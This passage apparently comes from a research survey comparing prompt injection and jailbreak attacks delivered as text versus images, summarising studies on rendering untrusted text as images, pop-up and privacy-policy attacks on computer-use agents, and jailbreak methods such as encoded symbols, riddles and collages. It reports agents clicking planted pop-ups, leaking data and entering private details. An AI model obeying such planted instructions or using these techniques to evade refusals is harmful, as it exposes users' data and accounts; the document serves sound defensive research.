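Even so, some difference between the channels remains. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) designed an agent whose planner writes the whole plan, with branches for different situations, before any screen content arrives. Planted instructions then can't add a step, whether they come as text or as pixels. But another model still has to look at the screen to choose a branch, and a fake button can lead it to the wrong one, an attack they call branch steering. They also note that security rules written for tools with a clear purpose, such as sending an email, are hard to apply to a click, because its effect depends on the screen. On this point they agree with researchers who see vision as a special weakness.

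*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) argues that some security decisions will still need a learned model, and that designers should tightly restrict what that model can observe. Designers would therefore want to know whether text or images mislead the model more easily.

### What "more vulnerable" can mean

Some of the disagreement is about words. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues argue mainly about success per attempt, in which the same instruction goes once through each channel. A real attacker may try many versions. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

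1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If attempts were independent, an attack that works 5 percent of the time would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a 95 percent chance in 60. An attack that works half the time is almost certain to succeed within 20. A tenfold difference in success rate per attempt can therefore nearly disappear after repeated attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that ignores one wording may ignore similar ones, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than this calculation predicts. Liu, Xu and colleagues measure success over repeated attempts by counting the attack on a case as successful if any of the first *k* candidate attacks works.

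An attacker can do much of the search for an adversarial image on their own copy of a model. The victim's agent then receives a single image produced by thousands of trial steps. Counting that image and one handwritten sentence as one attempt each would make vision look less secure than it is.

A channel can also be more vulnerable because it gives attackers more openings. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) lists three at each step of a computer use agent's work: the screenshot, the accessibility tree and tool output. In this sense, adding screenshots makes a text-reading agent more vulnerable, even if attacks through them seldom succeed.

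How easily a person can notice an attack varies as much within vision and within text as between the two. A screenshot can contain an obvious pop-up or, as in the attack by Chaikin and Sahib, lettering so faint that a person would probably miss it. The difference matters only if somebody watches the screen or reviews it later.

Finally, one channel may have fewer defences than the other. Text has more because researchers started there, although many text defences fail against attackers who adapt to them. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues say that hardly anyone has tested defences that inspect screenshots against attackers who know how those defences work, so low attack success rates in published tests may make the defences look stronger than they are.

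Each of these comparisons also depends on how far an attack must get to count as a success. Liu, Sun and colleagues record separately whether the model produces the attacker's text, whether the harness accepts it as an action, and whether anything on the computer changes. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues record whether the agent reaches the attacker's page, interacts with it, and completes the harmful action.

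### The questions that divide the views

Several disagreements remain once the terms are clear, and experiments could settle them:

1. Do agents trained to operate screens still obey written text more readily than the same words in an image? If they do, the case for text as the stronger channel extends to computer use agents. If not, it applies mainly to chat assistants and agents that call tools.
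2. When an image attack fails, has the model misread the words or declined to follow them? Protection that depends on misreading will fade as vision improves.
3. How much searching does it take to close the gap between the channels, and does that differ from model to model?
4. Do adversarial perturbations transfer to commercial models whose weights the attacker can't obtain? The claim that continuous pixels make vision a practical weakness rests largely on this.
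5. Does a reluctance to obey images give any protection against deception, where nothing on the screen issues a command? *DECEPTICON* (2025), a test of manipulative page design, gives some reason for doubt. GLM-4.5V, an older model, fell for the manipulation more often with a marked-up screenshot than with the accessibility tree alone.
6. Does an attack spread over both channels beat the best attack on either one when the victim is a computer use agent and the attacker can't touch the user's request?
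7. Can limits on authority prevent serious harm when the same click may be harmless on one screen and irreversible on the next? If they can, the ranking of the channels matters much less.

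## The same instruction as text and as an image

The simplest way to compare text and images is to give a model the same instruction once as text and once as a picture of that text, and count how often the model follows it. *Text as Images* (2023) made this comparison when open models still had trouble reading text in images. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, for example, scored more than 20 points lower when the instruction was in the picture. Leading models now read printed text almost perfectly, so poor reading can no longer explain most of the remaining difference.

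### Two instructions at once

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang and colleagues first gave six vision-language models one harmless instruction at a time. The models followed it nearly every time, whether it came as text or as an image. The researchers then gave the models 21 pairs of instructions that no single answer could satisfy, such as one to answer in French and one to answer in German. They varied which instruction was in the image and which came first, and ran each combination five times, for 420 queries per model.

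Every model followed the text more often than the image. The ratio was about 2 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 300 to 1 for Kimi-K2.6, so Kimi-K2.6 followed the image roughly once in the whole test. Neither instruction was an attack, so the test shows only which channel a model follows more often when it can follow only one.

That preference doesn't extend reliably to facts, so a model that rarely follows instructions in an image may still accept false claims in one. *Grounding on Request* (2026) gave models images and text that disagreed about what was true. All three models favoured the text on one benchmark, but both Qwen models favoured the image on two others. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, asked models questions about videos and suggested the same false answer either in the text prompt or as words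 on the video frames. On one benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the false answer in 57 percent of cases when it was on the frames and 54 percent when it was in the prompt. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the figures were 50 and 37 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the false answer more often when it was in the prompt (47 percent) than when it was on the frames (41 percent).

### Rendering untrusted text as a defence

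Zhang and colleagues call their rendering defence Pictionary. The harness takes any document or tool output that a stranger could have written, draws it as black text on a white background without filtering or rewriting it, and sends the model the picture instead of the text. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool descriptions remain text. Since the harness usually can't tell which tool outputs an attacker controls, it draws all of them.

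The researchers tested ten models on two benchmarks. In DirectInject, which they built, the user asks for a summary of an article, a piece of code, a résumé or an email, and the planted instruction is to make an unrelated tool call, such as a money transfer. The attack succeeds if the model calls that tool, even with the wrong details. In AgentDojo, an attack succeeds only if it produces the exact outcome the attacker wanted, and the researchers counted a case as a success if any of seven fixed attack texts worked.

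| Model | DirectInject, text | DirectInject, image | AgentDojo, text | AgentDojo, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% | 58.9% | 60.8% | 22.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% | 50.8% | 12.3% |
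| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 32.3% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% | 83.1% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 46.4% | 90.0% | 49.2% |

Rendering the text as an image never raised the attack success rate, but the rate after rendering varied widely between models. Four models still called the attacker's tool in roughly half or more of the DirectInject cases. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 already resisted these attacks almost completely as text, so rendering could improve their results only slightly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than any in the table.

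Misread account numbers could have made some attacks on *AgentDojo* fail by accident, because a payment to the wrong account doesn't count as a success. Zhang and colleagues checked this by also counting attempts with wrong or missing details. Success rates for image attacks rose by at most 6.2 percentage points, so copying errors explain only a small part of the gap between text and images.

Attacks on Qwen3.6-plus, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded 6 to 8 percentage points less often when the image showed the instruction inside a mock page of search results than when it showed the same words as plain black text. A familiar page layout may encourage a model to treat the words as content to read instead of orders, but the experiment doesn't rule out other visual differences as the cause.

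### What the command asks for

In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu and colleagues tested whether the protection depends on the command. They planted a command in each of 191 question-answering sources, including research papers and sets of encyclopedia-style passages. An append command requires an extra line containing a marker after the answer, a format command requires the marker and the answer on one line, and a replace command requires a fixed phrase instead of the answer. The system prompt described the source as untrusted. The question, the source and the wording of the command were the same in the text and image channels.

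| Model | Append, text → image | Format, text → image | Replace, text → image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78% → 5.01% | 71.72% → 11.35% | 98.73% → 77.96% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.95% → 0.00% | 72.12% → 0.00% | 29.53% → 1.12% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.46% → 0.00% | 5.11% → 0.00% | 0.93% → 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97% → 47.27% | 97.85% → 59.79% | 30.57% → 0.24% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10% → 4.48% | 61.63% → 1.92% | 0.24% → 0.00% |
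| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87% → 0.61% | 89.26% → 6.69% | 3.60% → 0.00% |

GPT-5-nano obeyed the append command in 77.95 percent of text documents and in none of the images. Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed the replace command in 98.73 percent of text documents and 77.96 percent of images. Qwen obeyed this command more often than any other, both in text and in images, while the other five models almost never obeyed it in an image. A developer who tested Qwen only with append commands would wrongly conclude that rendering documents as images had nearly solved the problem.

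Most of these models are small or inexpensive, and stronger ones are available. The size of the gap is also a poor measure of safety. Haiku 5.5, for example, has a tiny gap because it ignored nearly all the commands, whether they appeared as text or as images.

How the page presents a command can change the result as much as the choice of model. In a further test on 90 of the sources, Liu and colleagues put the command on its own page and worded it to refer to the user's question. Qwen then carried out append commands exactly as specified in 51 to 59 percent of images, compared with 5 percent overall in the main test. Sharper pages and larger type each raised the rate at which Qwen obeyed the replace command by more than 25 percentage points across the range tested. Coarser pages were safer, but Qwen's score for answering the original questions fell from 48.7 to 42.2 at the coarsest setting.

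### Attackers who keep trying

To test an attacker who can retry, Liu and colleagues wrote candidate commands with varied introductions and wording. They ranked the candidates on 30 sources, separately for text and images, then tried up to eight of them in that fixed order on 60 other sources. A source counted as successfully attacked if any candidate produced exactly the result the attacker wanted.

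For Qwen, this small search nearly closed the gap between images and text. With one candidate, append commands succeeded 37 percentage points less often in images than in text, and with eight the difference was 3 points. Format commands reached 100 percent in both channels. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed the same pattern for append and format commands but still resisted replacement commands in images. For GPT-5-nano, a clear gap remained for all three commands after eight candidates. An attacker who can retry can therefore remove most of the difference on some models but not on others, at least with a search this small.

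Zhang and colleagues put much more effort into breaking their own defence. One program used reinforcement learning to find short strings that made an existing attack more effective. An AI agent wrote complete attack texts and revised them after reading the target model's replies. Seven human experts also spent 144 hours on the task, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model in at least one channel.

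The researchers then pooled the attacks from all three sources and replayed them on six models, as text and as images. They used about 45 combinations of a banking task and an attacker's goal, and counted a combination as compromised if any attack in the pool worked. Rendering the attacks as images cut the share of compromised combinations from 97.6 to 9.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 83.3 to 31.0 percent for GPT-5.4 mini and from 77.8 to 40.0 percent for Kimi-K2.6. The share barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, falling from 100 to 97.8 percent.

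The gap nearly disappeared for the two strongest models in this test. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 14.3 to 11.9 percent and GPT-5.5 from 19.0 to 16.7, a difference of about one case each. The large drop for Haiku 4.5 was measured with a system prompt stating that the model had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. With the default prompt, no attack on Haiku succeeded in the reported trials, often because the model put off payments that the user had left vague.

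Attacks designed for text often failed when the harness converted them to images, but attacks designed for images did better on some models. On DirectInject, text-optimized strings rendered as images succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 14.3 percent of cases, while image-optimized strings succeeded in 56.1 percent. The figures for GPT-5.4 mini were 0 and 1 percent. Testing an image defence only with converted text attacks would therefore have underestimated the attack success rate against Gemini by a factor of about four.

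All these attackers could choose only the words, because the harness controlled how the image was drawn. An attacker who also designs the image has more freedom. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) uses that freedom to refine visual injections against models it can only query.

### Reading a command without obeying it

Liu and colleagues ran two extra tests on the same pages to find out whether image attacks failed because the model misread the command or because it ignored it. In one, the user asked the model to copy out the planted passage. In the other, the user asked the model which of four operations the passage called for and the exact text it specified.

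Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite copied 91 percent of the append commands from images and correctly identified 91 percent, but obeyed only 38 percent. GPT-5-nano copied 52 percent, identified 64 percent and obeyed none. Qwen copied 67 percent and obeyed none of those it had copied correctly. When the commands were given as text, Qwen almost never copied them because it carried them out instead, as it did in 89 of 90 attempts with the replace command.

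A further test replaced Qwen's page images with transcripts made by optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of text back into text. Qwen obeyed append and format commands in 41.8 percent of the transcripts, compared with 71.0 percent of the original texts and 1.1 percent of the images. The transcripts contained errors, which mostly stopped Qwen from reproducing the marker exactly rather than from attempting the operation. A harness that adds a plain transcript to help its agent read the screen could therefore restore much of the effectiveness that a planted command loses as an image.

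The user's permission also changed how models responded to the same image. When the user said the model could carry out the operation in the source, without restating it, Gemini followed the instruction every time, in both text and images. Qwen also followed image instructions much more often with permission. GPT-5-nano followed nearly all the permitted text instructions but far fewer of the permitted image instructions.

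Failure to read the words therefore can't explain most of the failed append and format attacks on these models. Legibility still matters, as Qwen's response to larger type shows. But improving a model's ability to read text in images would not necessarily remove the protection on its own, because in many cases the model had already read the command.

### Where an image command is stored

Liu and colleagues also looked inside Qwen, whose weights are public. A language model produces each new word by drawing on earlier positions in its input, a process called attention. The researchers blocked attention to the positions that held the planted command and checked whether Qwen still followed it.

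With text, blocking those positions cut the attack's success rate from 90.6 percent to zero for append commands and from 83.3 percent to zero for format commands. With images, blocking the visual tokens that covered the command cut it only from 53.1 to 46.9 percent for append commands and from 79.2 to 76.0 percent for format commands. Only blocking the whole page brought both to zero.

This happens because the vision encoder mixes information between patches. To confirm it, the researchers made two versions of a page that differed only in the marker named by the command. They blocked the area of the command and replaced the visual tokens for the rest of the page with those from the other version. Qwen's answers then matched those it gave for the other version, even though the pixels outside the command were identical. Information about the marker had spread into tokens for parts of the page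 where it didn't appear.

A defender can't reliably remove a command in an image by deleting the visual tokens that cover it. Covering the pixels before encoding is safer, because substituting tokens from a clean page removed the command's effect. So far the evidence comes from 48 sources and one eight-billion-parameter model.

### Why models obey text more readily

Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation that training gives text its authority by comparing four open models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. For Qwen3.5-9B, tuning raised the success rate of text attacks from 2.4 to 69.0 percent and of image attacks from 0 to 4.8 percent. For InternVL3.5-1B, the success rate of text attacks rose from 14.3 to 90.5 percent, while that of image attacks stayed at zero.

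The larger InternVL3.5-38B fits the account less well. Before tuning, text attacks succeeded in 50.0 percent of cases and image attacks in 2.4 percent, so tuning seems to widen a gap that can exist beforehand. The comparison also can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of everything else developers do between the two versions of a model.

In a second experiment, the researchers rendered 12,379 ordinary instructions as images and fine-tuned three open models to answer them. The training examples contained no attacks, but image injections then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often on all three models. This is stronger causal evidence than the first experiment, because the researchers controlled what the models learned. However, they didn't fine-tune a matching set of models on the same instructions as text, so part of the increase may reflect a greater tendency to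 follow instructions in any form.

Speech gives a similar result. When Zhang and colleagues converted the untrusted documents to audio, the attack success rate fell from 27.3 to 1.3 percent on GPT-Audio-Mini and from 50.5 to 15.8 percent on Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. This supports the idea that models have learned to give written text special authority, and is evidence against explanations specific to vision.

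### What rendering costs

Showing an agent a document as an image is useful only if the agent can still do its task. On a customer-service benchmark with long conversations, the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested lost only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points when given images instead of text. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, Kimi-K2.6 kept its success rate of 65 percent, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66 to 56 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 66 to 57 percent.

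Code editing suffers because an agent often has to quote a line exactly before it can change it. Haiku 4.5's edits failed because of a misquoted line 37.4 percent of the time, up from 0.8 percent, although the agent could often try again. The models copied at least 97 percent of words correctly from images of *AgentDojo* material, but the errors clustered in long strings of digits. Haiku 4.5 correctly copied 92.7 percent of words that contained a digit or belonged to an email or web address, an error rate that could do real damage if the agent pays invoices.

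When the researchers rendered long tool outputs as one tall image, Haiku 4.5's success on legitimate tasks fell from 90 to 14 percent, largely because Anthropic's interface rejected the oversized images. Splitting the same material into pages raised success to 99 percent. Rendering text as images also raised the cost of a task by 26 to 55 percent in six settings, since the image of a short tool output uses more tokens than its text.

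Liu and colleagues also found that switching from text to images lowered some models' scores more on complex questions than on simple ones. On the original questions, five of the six models scored about as well from images as from text, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost about 7 percent of its score. But when a question required two separate pieces of evidence, Qwen kept only 62 percent of its text score and GPT-5-nano 89 percent. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models given images often do worse mainly because they reason less, even when they can see the words and know the answer. That may explain part of Qwen's drop, though Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

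### Harmful requests in pictures

Much of the evidence that vision is the weaker channel comes from jailbreaks, which depend on refusal as well as obedience. The chance that words in an image produce the attacker's result can be written as

*P*(success) = *r* × *f* × (1 − *q*)

where *r* is the chance that the model reads the words, *f* the chance that it then treats them as a task to carry out, and *q* the chance that it refuses the task as harmful. In an injection with a harmless goal, *q* is close to zero and most of the difference between channels comes from *f*. In a jailbreak, the user usually tells the model in text to follow the picture, which pushes *f* towards 1 and makes *q* decisive. An image can lower both *f* and *q*, so the two kinds of test can point in opposite directions.

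In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) varied *r*. They gave four models 1,000 harmful prompts as text and as images in twelve type sizes, with an instruction to follow the image. The test is closer to a jailbreak than to the prompt injection they describe, because the instruction to follow the image comes from the user. A GPT-4o judge counted any answer with useful harmful detail as a success, even if it included warnings.

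| Model | Text | Smallest type (6 pixels) | Most effective type size | Upright, 20-pixel type | Same type, turned 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 0.3% | 7.7% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 1.2% | 21.6% | 18.0% | 8.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 75.5% | 74.5% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 23.9% | 48.2% | 43.4% | 24.9% |

Success rose steeply between 6 and 10 pixels, where the models began to read reliably, and then levelled off. Rotating the image by 30 degrees roughly halved success for Claude, Mistral and Qwen. The paper describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation, but its figures show the drop, which Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues report correctly in a later summary for Cisco. Stronger models have since replaced all four models.

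The team also used two embedding models, which turn text and images into comparable vectors, to measure the distance between each picture and its text. Pictures closer to their text tended to succeed more often, with correlations between distance and success of −0.71 to −0.93 across font sizes. Much of that relationship may reflect legibility. Beyond 12 pixels, the distance kept shrinking but success hardly changed.

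Text worked much better than images on GPT-4o and Claude, but the prompts came from a collection of attacks that people and programs had built to defeat refusals in text. The results therefore don't necessarily contradict the claim that models refuse less often when a request is in a picture. Some prompts included strings computed token by token, which an image encoder doesn't receive in the same form. On GPT-4o, prompts with one type of computed string succeeded in 76.4 percent of cases as text and 4.9 percent as images. On Qwen they worked equally well both ways, perhaps because Qwen would answer the readable request even without the string.

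Studies that start with plain requests find that drawing the words in an image does little against some commercial models. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful requests drawn as text in images succeeded in at most 1 percent of cases on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 73 percent on the open model GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Spreading the request over a collage of pictures raised success on GPT-4o to 28 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for the bare request in text.

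Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, offer a reason for the difference. They asked ten open models, in neutral wording, for the steps of whatever an image showed. The models refused 61 to 100 percent of the time when the image contained harmful words, but only 10 to 93 percent when it showed a harmful scene without words. Refusal depended heavily on neurons that respond to harmful text, which averaged 88 per model, or fewer than one in ten thousand. A sentence in an image can still activate these neurons once the model has read it, but a photograph with the same meaning may not.

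*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) compared disguised requests in matched text and image versions. One attack encoded the request in invented symbols and supplied a key. With five attempts per request, the image version succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5 for 40.9 percent of requests and the text version for 10.7 percent. On Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B, the two versions had almost equal success rates. When the researchers hid the request in riddles instead, the text version succeeded more often on every model with results for both versions, partly because models misunderstood the picture riddles more often. On Haiku 4.5, the text riddles succeeded for 39.6 percent of requests and the picture riddles for 13.8 percent. Images help a jailbreak when the model can still work out what the request means but doesn't recognize that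 it should refuse.

Poor image quality has had opposite effects in different studies. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026) found that models' defences against harmful requests broke down as image resolution fell, whereas tiny type and heavy blur weakened the attacks of Balakrishnan and colleagues. The reason may be that moderate damage could make refusal less likely while leaving the words readable, but severe damage would make them unreadable. No study has yet measured both effects on the same prompts.

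*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) attached a blank image to written requests and found that some models became stricter and others more permissive. Comparing text alone with text in an image therefore changes both the format of the instruction and whether an image is present. Researchers can separate these effects by also testing the text with a blank or unrelated image.

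### From documents to desktops

The best evidence that a planted command is weaker as an image than as text comes from tests with documents and tool outputs. Zhang et al. and Liu et al. used images that were mostly clean pages of black text, and they counted an attack as successful if it caused a tool call or changed the written answer. Neither group had an agent look at a live desktop and choose where to click. The fine-tuning experiment supports the expectation that training on screens would shrink the gap, but none of these studies measured a model before and after such training.

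*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes a small but rare comparison on a working browser agent. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, since replaced by stronger models, in a calendar application. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 runs when the agent read the accessibility tree and in 11 of 105 when it also received a screenshot. The difference could easily be chance, and no version of the agent worked from screenshots alone. The result fits the idea that adding a screenshot gives no protection when the same command still arrives as text.

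A browser agent that reads both a page's text and a screenshot of it would have to give up the text to gain the benefit of rendering text as an image. It would then lose the exact addresses and numbers, which are harder to copy from an image. An agent that sees only the screen doesn't have this choice, and it has no text to check when a digit is unclear or a sentence looks suspicious.

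## Readable instructions on the screen

In the tests with documents and tool outputs, models were less likely to follow a command in a picture than the same command as text. Computer use agents face a harder situation than models that summarize documents, because they have to click or type at almost every step and text from strangers appears among the controls they need. Several research groups have put readable instructions in pop-ups, emails, reviews and privacy policies and counted how often agents acted on them. Few of these experiments include a matching text version, and in some the agent could also read the instructions as text.

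### Pop-ups that mention the user's task

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added pop-ups to tasks from two existing test sets: 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, where agents do everyday jobs on a desktop, and 72 from VisualWebArena, where they use copies of websites. Some agents worked from plain screenshots, while others received a screenshot with numbered boxes and the accessibility tree.

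Each pop-up contained a short summary of the user's request, an instruction to click at a particular position, and a label that made it look like a button. Agents that used the accessibility tree also received a text description of the pop-up in the tree. The harness inserted a pop-up at every step where the screen had room for one and ignored any click on it. The attack success rate is the share of steps with a pop-up in which the agent clicked it.

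On OSWorld, agents given plain screenshots clicked the pop-up in 80 percent of steps with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 93 percent with GPT-4 Turbo, and 96 to 100 percent with GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents given numbered boxes and the accessibility tree clicked it in 89 to 95 percent of steps on OSWorld and 62 to 78 percent on VisualWebArena. Agents clicked a blank pop-up in at most 4 percent of steps, so nearly all of the effect came from the words. Much stronger models have since replaced all five.

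The attacker in this test knew what the user had asked for, which an advertiser normally would not. When a language model instead guessed the request from the contents of the screen, the attack's success rate fell from 93 to 54 percent for GPT-4 Turbo with plain screenshots, and from 62 to 8 percent for GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. Without exact coordinates, the plain-screenshot agent clicked the pop-up in only 11 percent of steps, because it had trouble locating it. Current models are much better at locating things on a screen, so this is probably less of a problem now.

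When a fake virus warning replaced the summary of the user's request, GPT-4 Turbo with plain screenshots still clicked in 90 percent of steps on OSWorld. With the accessibility tree, which repeated the warning as text, it clicked in 58 percent. Zhang, Yu and Yang suspect that safety training on text made the second agent more careful. That would support the argument that such training protects less well against pictures, although the two agents also differed in how they specified a click.

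When the pop-up mentioned the user's task, text made the attack stronger. Removing the description from the accessibility tree cut the attack's success rate from 92 to 68 percent on OSWorld and from 62 to 43 percent on VisualWebArena. Most of the effect therefore came from the picture.

Measuring clicks per step can make an attack look weaker than it is, since a single click may be enough to start a download. In one variant with a warning in the prompt at every step, GPT-4 Turbo clicked the pop-up in about 10 percent of steps but at least once in 44 percent of tasks. The reasoning that agents wrote before acting also did not always show that something was wrong. In one successful attack, the agent correctly described the field it meant to click, then clicked at the attacker's coordinates instead.

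Zhang, Zhong and colleagues later gave the attacker fewer advantages. Their pop-ups imitated routine requests to verify, sign in or grant a permission, and used the same six texts on ten websites without mentioning the user's task or any coordinates. They also applied a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if the agent downloaded the attacker's file, typed into a false login form or approved a permission on the attacker's page. An agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B took one of these actions in 92.0 percent of 540 runs when it had only screenshots, and in 89.3 percent when it also had a list of the page's interactive elements. The pop-up's message appeared only in the screenshot in both versions, so the list gave almost no protection.

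Pages that the researchers refined against Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, also worked on Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B, in 84 to 95 percent of runs on average across the defences they tested. They did not try any of the leading commercial models. Real websites often ask people to sign in again, so such a request is less suspicious than an instruction to click at a certain pixel.

### From the first click to the finished attack

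Cao and colleagues studied the consequences of attacks with VPI-Bench, a benchmark of 306 cases on replicas of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. The planted instruction is in a pop-up on the first three and in a message on the other two. The user asks for something ordinary, such as the cheapest pair of glasses or a summary of the news, while the attacker wants the agent to alter the user's files, leak private data or send messages. About 55 percent of cases combine an unauthorized action with a leak.

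Three language models read the record of each run and decided by majority vote whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it. Their decisions matched human labels 98 percent of the time for attempts and 95 percent for completion. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent attempted the task, then the percentage in which it completed it, averaged over three runs.

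| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 48 / 32 | 59 / 37 | 19 / 17 | 59 / 46 | 39 / 37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 6 / 4 | 18 / 12 | 1 / 0 | 54 / 51 | 46 / 45 |
| GPT-5, browser | 100 / 97 | 100 / 84 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 77 | 57 / 50 |
| GPT-4o, browser | 100 / 88 | 100 / 84 | 95 / 49 | 67 / 60 | 45 / 40 |
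| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 97 | 23 / 17 | 42 / 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 100 / 97 | 100 / 84 | 95 / 84 | 87 / 73 | 57 / 47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, browser | 100 / 74 | 98 / 86 | 100 / 88 | 63 / 53 | 50 / 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3, browser | 100 / 79 | 100 / 75 | 100 / 83 | 80 / 70 | 57 / 42 |

The browser agents look far more vulnerable, but their results are weak evidence about vision. They ran on Browser Use, which gives the model text from the page as well as a screenshot, and the planted words were in the HTML. DeepSeek-V3 does not accept images, yet it attempted the attacker's task in every pop-up case. Text alone misled that agent and may have been enough to mislead the others.

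The two computer use agents worked from screenshots, so only their results come close to a test of the image channel. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the attacker's task in 17 to 46 percent of cases, depending on the site, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0 to 51 percent. Stronger Claude models have since replaced both.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in both groups, but its results are not a clean comparison of channels, because the two groups faced different cases and Anthropic's framework included extra protection against prompt injection. In the pop-up cases, the model attempted every attack as a browser agent and 19 to 59 percent as a computer use agent. On Messenger the order was reversed, with 23 percent for the browser agent and 59 percent for the computer use agent. Cao and colleagues credit the extra protection for the lower rates.

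Agents were also much more likely to attempt an attack when the attacker's request fitted the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attack in 97 percent of email cases when the user asked it to reply to messages, and in 17 percent when the user asked for a summary. Replying already involves sending things to other people, so a planted request to send something looks like part of the task.

The same explanation may apply to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which recognized the attack and declined to act in about two thirds of cases on Booking.com and BBC News, but in fewer than 16 percent on email. A request for a file on the user's computer is normal in an email but strange in a pop-up on a news site. Both attacks count as visual prompt injection, but on this evidence the success rate can vary more between them than between two models from the same company.

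### Commands in the fine print

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, put commands in privacy policies, which few people read closely. They used 39 tasks on 19 real websites, mostly for travel, housing, health and government services, and made a privacy policy open before the agent could finish. The policy contained a command and a plausible reason for collecting the user's data. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the command, for example by opening a phishing page and entering private details that the task didn't require.

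This worked in 74 percent of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 72 percent with DeepSeek-V3, 67 percent with GPT-4o, 59 percent with Llama 3.3 70B, 41 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 18 percent with OpenAI's Operator. All six are now old. The reason given in the policy seems to have helped. When a form simply included a field for irrelevant private data, five of the six agents filled it in only 8 to 26 percent of the time, while Claude did so 77 percent of the time.

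People did no better when they carried out the tasks themselves. Of 39 participants, 38 accepted the policy, and 35 of them then entered sensitive information, which the study counted as a successful attack. They used invented personal details, which may have made them less careful than they would be with their own. Even so, the result weakens the assumption that a user who checks the agent's work would catch whatever is visible on the screen.

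Chen, Ma and colleagues argue that agents give all visible text equal weight, whereas people concentrate on what stands out. They also describe all six agents as screenshot-based, but this cannot be right because DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B take only text. Every agent except Operator ran on Browser Use, so Operator's result, in which attacks succeeded in 7 of 39 tasks, is the only one likely to reflect the image channel alone. Operator completed fewer than half of these tasks, so some of its apparent resistance may be because it didn't get far enough to be misled.

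Attacks in long documents may work better against agents that read the page's text, because these agents can receive a whole policy at once. An agent with only a screenshot sees just the part that fits in the window unless it scrolls. The study did not test this.

### Reviews and comments on a phone

*MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the image channel more cleanly by giving models only a phone screenshot and the user's request. The researchers started with 96 screenshots from ten popular apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok. Their software found places where ordinary users can write, such as reviews and profile descriptions, composed text to fit each one, and rejected drafts that read like overt commands. An image-editing model then drew the text in the app's own style, producing 1,111 altered screenshots.

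An attack succeeded if the model's next action was the one the attacker wanted. Attacks succeeded in 30.2 percent of cases with GPT-4o-mini, 28.9 percent with Qwen3-VL-8B, 28.6 percent with GLM-4.5V, 25.0 percent with Qwen3-VL-30B and 23.0 percent with Qwen3-VL-32B. These are small or older models, and the test included none built specifically to operate screens.

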